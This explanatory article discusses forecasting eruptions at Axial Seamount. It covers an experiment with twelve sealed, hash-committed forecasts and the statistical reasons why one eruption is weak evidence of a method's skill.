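In slides for a meeting about the seafloor observatory, Chadwick (2026) moved the deadline again, to the end of 2026. The new forecast compares the volcano's swelling with its earthquakes. According to Science News, it assumes the next eruption will begin once the volcano reaches about 500 earthquakes a day.

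A single success proves little about a forecasting method. In 2015, this approach had produced one forecast, which was correct. Because the forecasts were public, everyone could also see the later failures.

### Twelve sealed forecasts

Lei and colleagues, including Chadwick and Nooner, launched an experiment with sealed forecasts on 8 November 2025. They fit the log-periodic version of the power law to seafloor uplift and earthquake strain. This version treats bursts of unrest as information about the failure time.

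About once a month, the team writes a forecast and keeps it secret. A standard computer function called SHA-256 turns the forecast file into a 64-character code, which the team immediately publishes in a public archive that records the date. Changing even one letter of the forecast would produce a different code, and in practice nobody can work out the forecast from the code. After the next eruption, the team will release the files so that anyone can recompute the codes and confirm that the forecasts are the originals.

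The secrecy is meant to prevent speculation and public alarm. This concern is reasonable even at a harmless volcano, as worried people on the Oregon coast have emailed Chadwick. But secrecy also means that outside scientists cannot examine or criticise a forecast until after the eruption.

Under this arrangement, the team cannot adjust a forecast after learning the eruption date or choose the data with that date in mind. Nor can it quietly drop a bad forecast, because the list of codes shows how many files exist. The time of the eruption should also be hard to dispute. At Pinatubo, an analyst could choose between several events as "the" eruption, but when Axial erupted in 2015 the seafloor sank by 2.5 metres. Oregon State University's *Has Axial Seamount erupted yet?* describes an automatic alarm that responds when the seafloor rises or falls faster than 10 cm an hour.

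Lei and colleagues have also left open the statistical criteria for success, which they plan to develop after releasing the forecasts. By then they will know both the forecasts and the eruption date, so they could, even unintentionally, choose criteria that suit the result. Publishing a scoring rule now would prevent this without revealing any forecast.

A scoring rule would also have to specify which forecast date counts. The team fits three records (uplift at one station, the difference in uplift between two stations, and earthquake strain) and estimates the uncertainty of each in three ways. This gives nine probability distributions, and one of them may well fall close to the eruption date by chance. The rule should therefore score the integrated forecast, in which the team combines the results.

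The team may change the method during the experiment, provided it documents the adjustments. This is sensible if the aim is to improve the model, but a good forecast in the twelfth file would not necessarily validate the model used in the first. The team also set no fixed date for opening the files if the volcano stays quiet, and plans to release them "at a later date" if the forecasts prove incorrect.

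### What one eruption can show

If the sealed forecasts repeatedly gave a narrow range of dates and Axial erupted well outside it, that one eruption would be enough to show that the model had failed there, at least in the form used for those forecasts. Forecasts that settled on the correct month well before the eruption would be the best real-time evidence so far for the log-periodic version.

One correct forecast would still be weak evidence for a success rate. A three-month window picked at random within a two-year period in which the volcano is certain to erupt would be right one time in eight. A single success by a model is notable, but luck remains a realistic explanation, as it was in 2015.

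Twelve forecasts of one eruption tend to be right or wrong together because each uses most of the same data as the one before, so they do not amount to twelve independent tests either. A forecaster who predicted every month that the volcano would erupt within a year would eventually be right, and would finish with up to twelve correct forecasts in a row. To show skill, the sealed forecasts have to do better than a simple alternative, such as Chadwick's earthquake threshold or the average time between eruptions.

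Lei and colleagues set out to test whether forecasts can beat chance "within well-defined confidence bounds". That requires many eruptions, because a method that gets four out of ten right could still have a true success rate anywhere from about 17% to 69%. Axial's last three eruptions came 13 and 4 years apart, so ten more could take most of a century. Collecting enough cases would require running the same protocol at many volcanoes, including some where unrest fades without an eruption.

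Laboratories can collect live tests much faster. *Real-time forecasting of sample failure in laboratory rock deformation experiments* describes a system that streams data from a rock press to an online portal, where several models forecast in parallel when the sample will break while the experiment runs. Its developers built it partly because earlier laboratory work suffered from retrospective selection bias. They call it a best-case scenario, and like the earlier laboratory tests, it cannot measure false alarms.

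The latest version of the Axial document, dated 10 November 2026, lists twelve sealed forecasts, the last based on data up to 28 October. The volcano had not erupted by then, so all twelve remain sealed. Chadwick's open forecast expires at the end of December 2026. The experiment also depends on the seafloor network continuing to operate. The US government had proposed an 80% cut to the programme that runs it, and as of December 2025 its managers had secured support only through summer 2026, but the network was still supplying data in late October.
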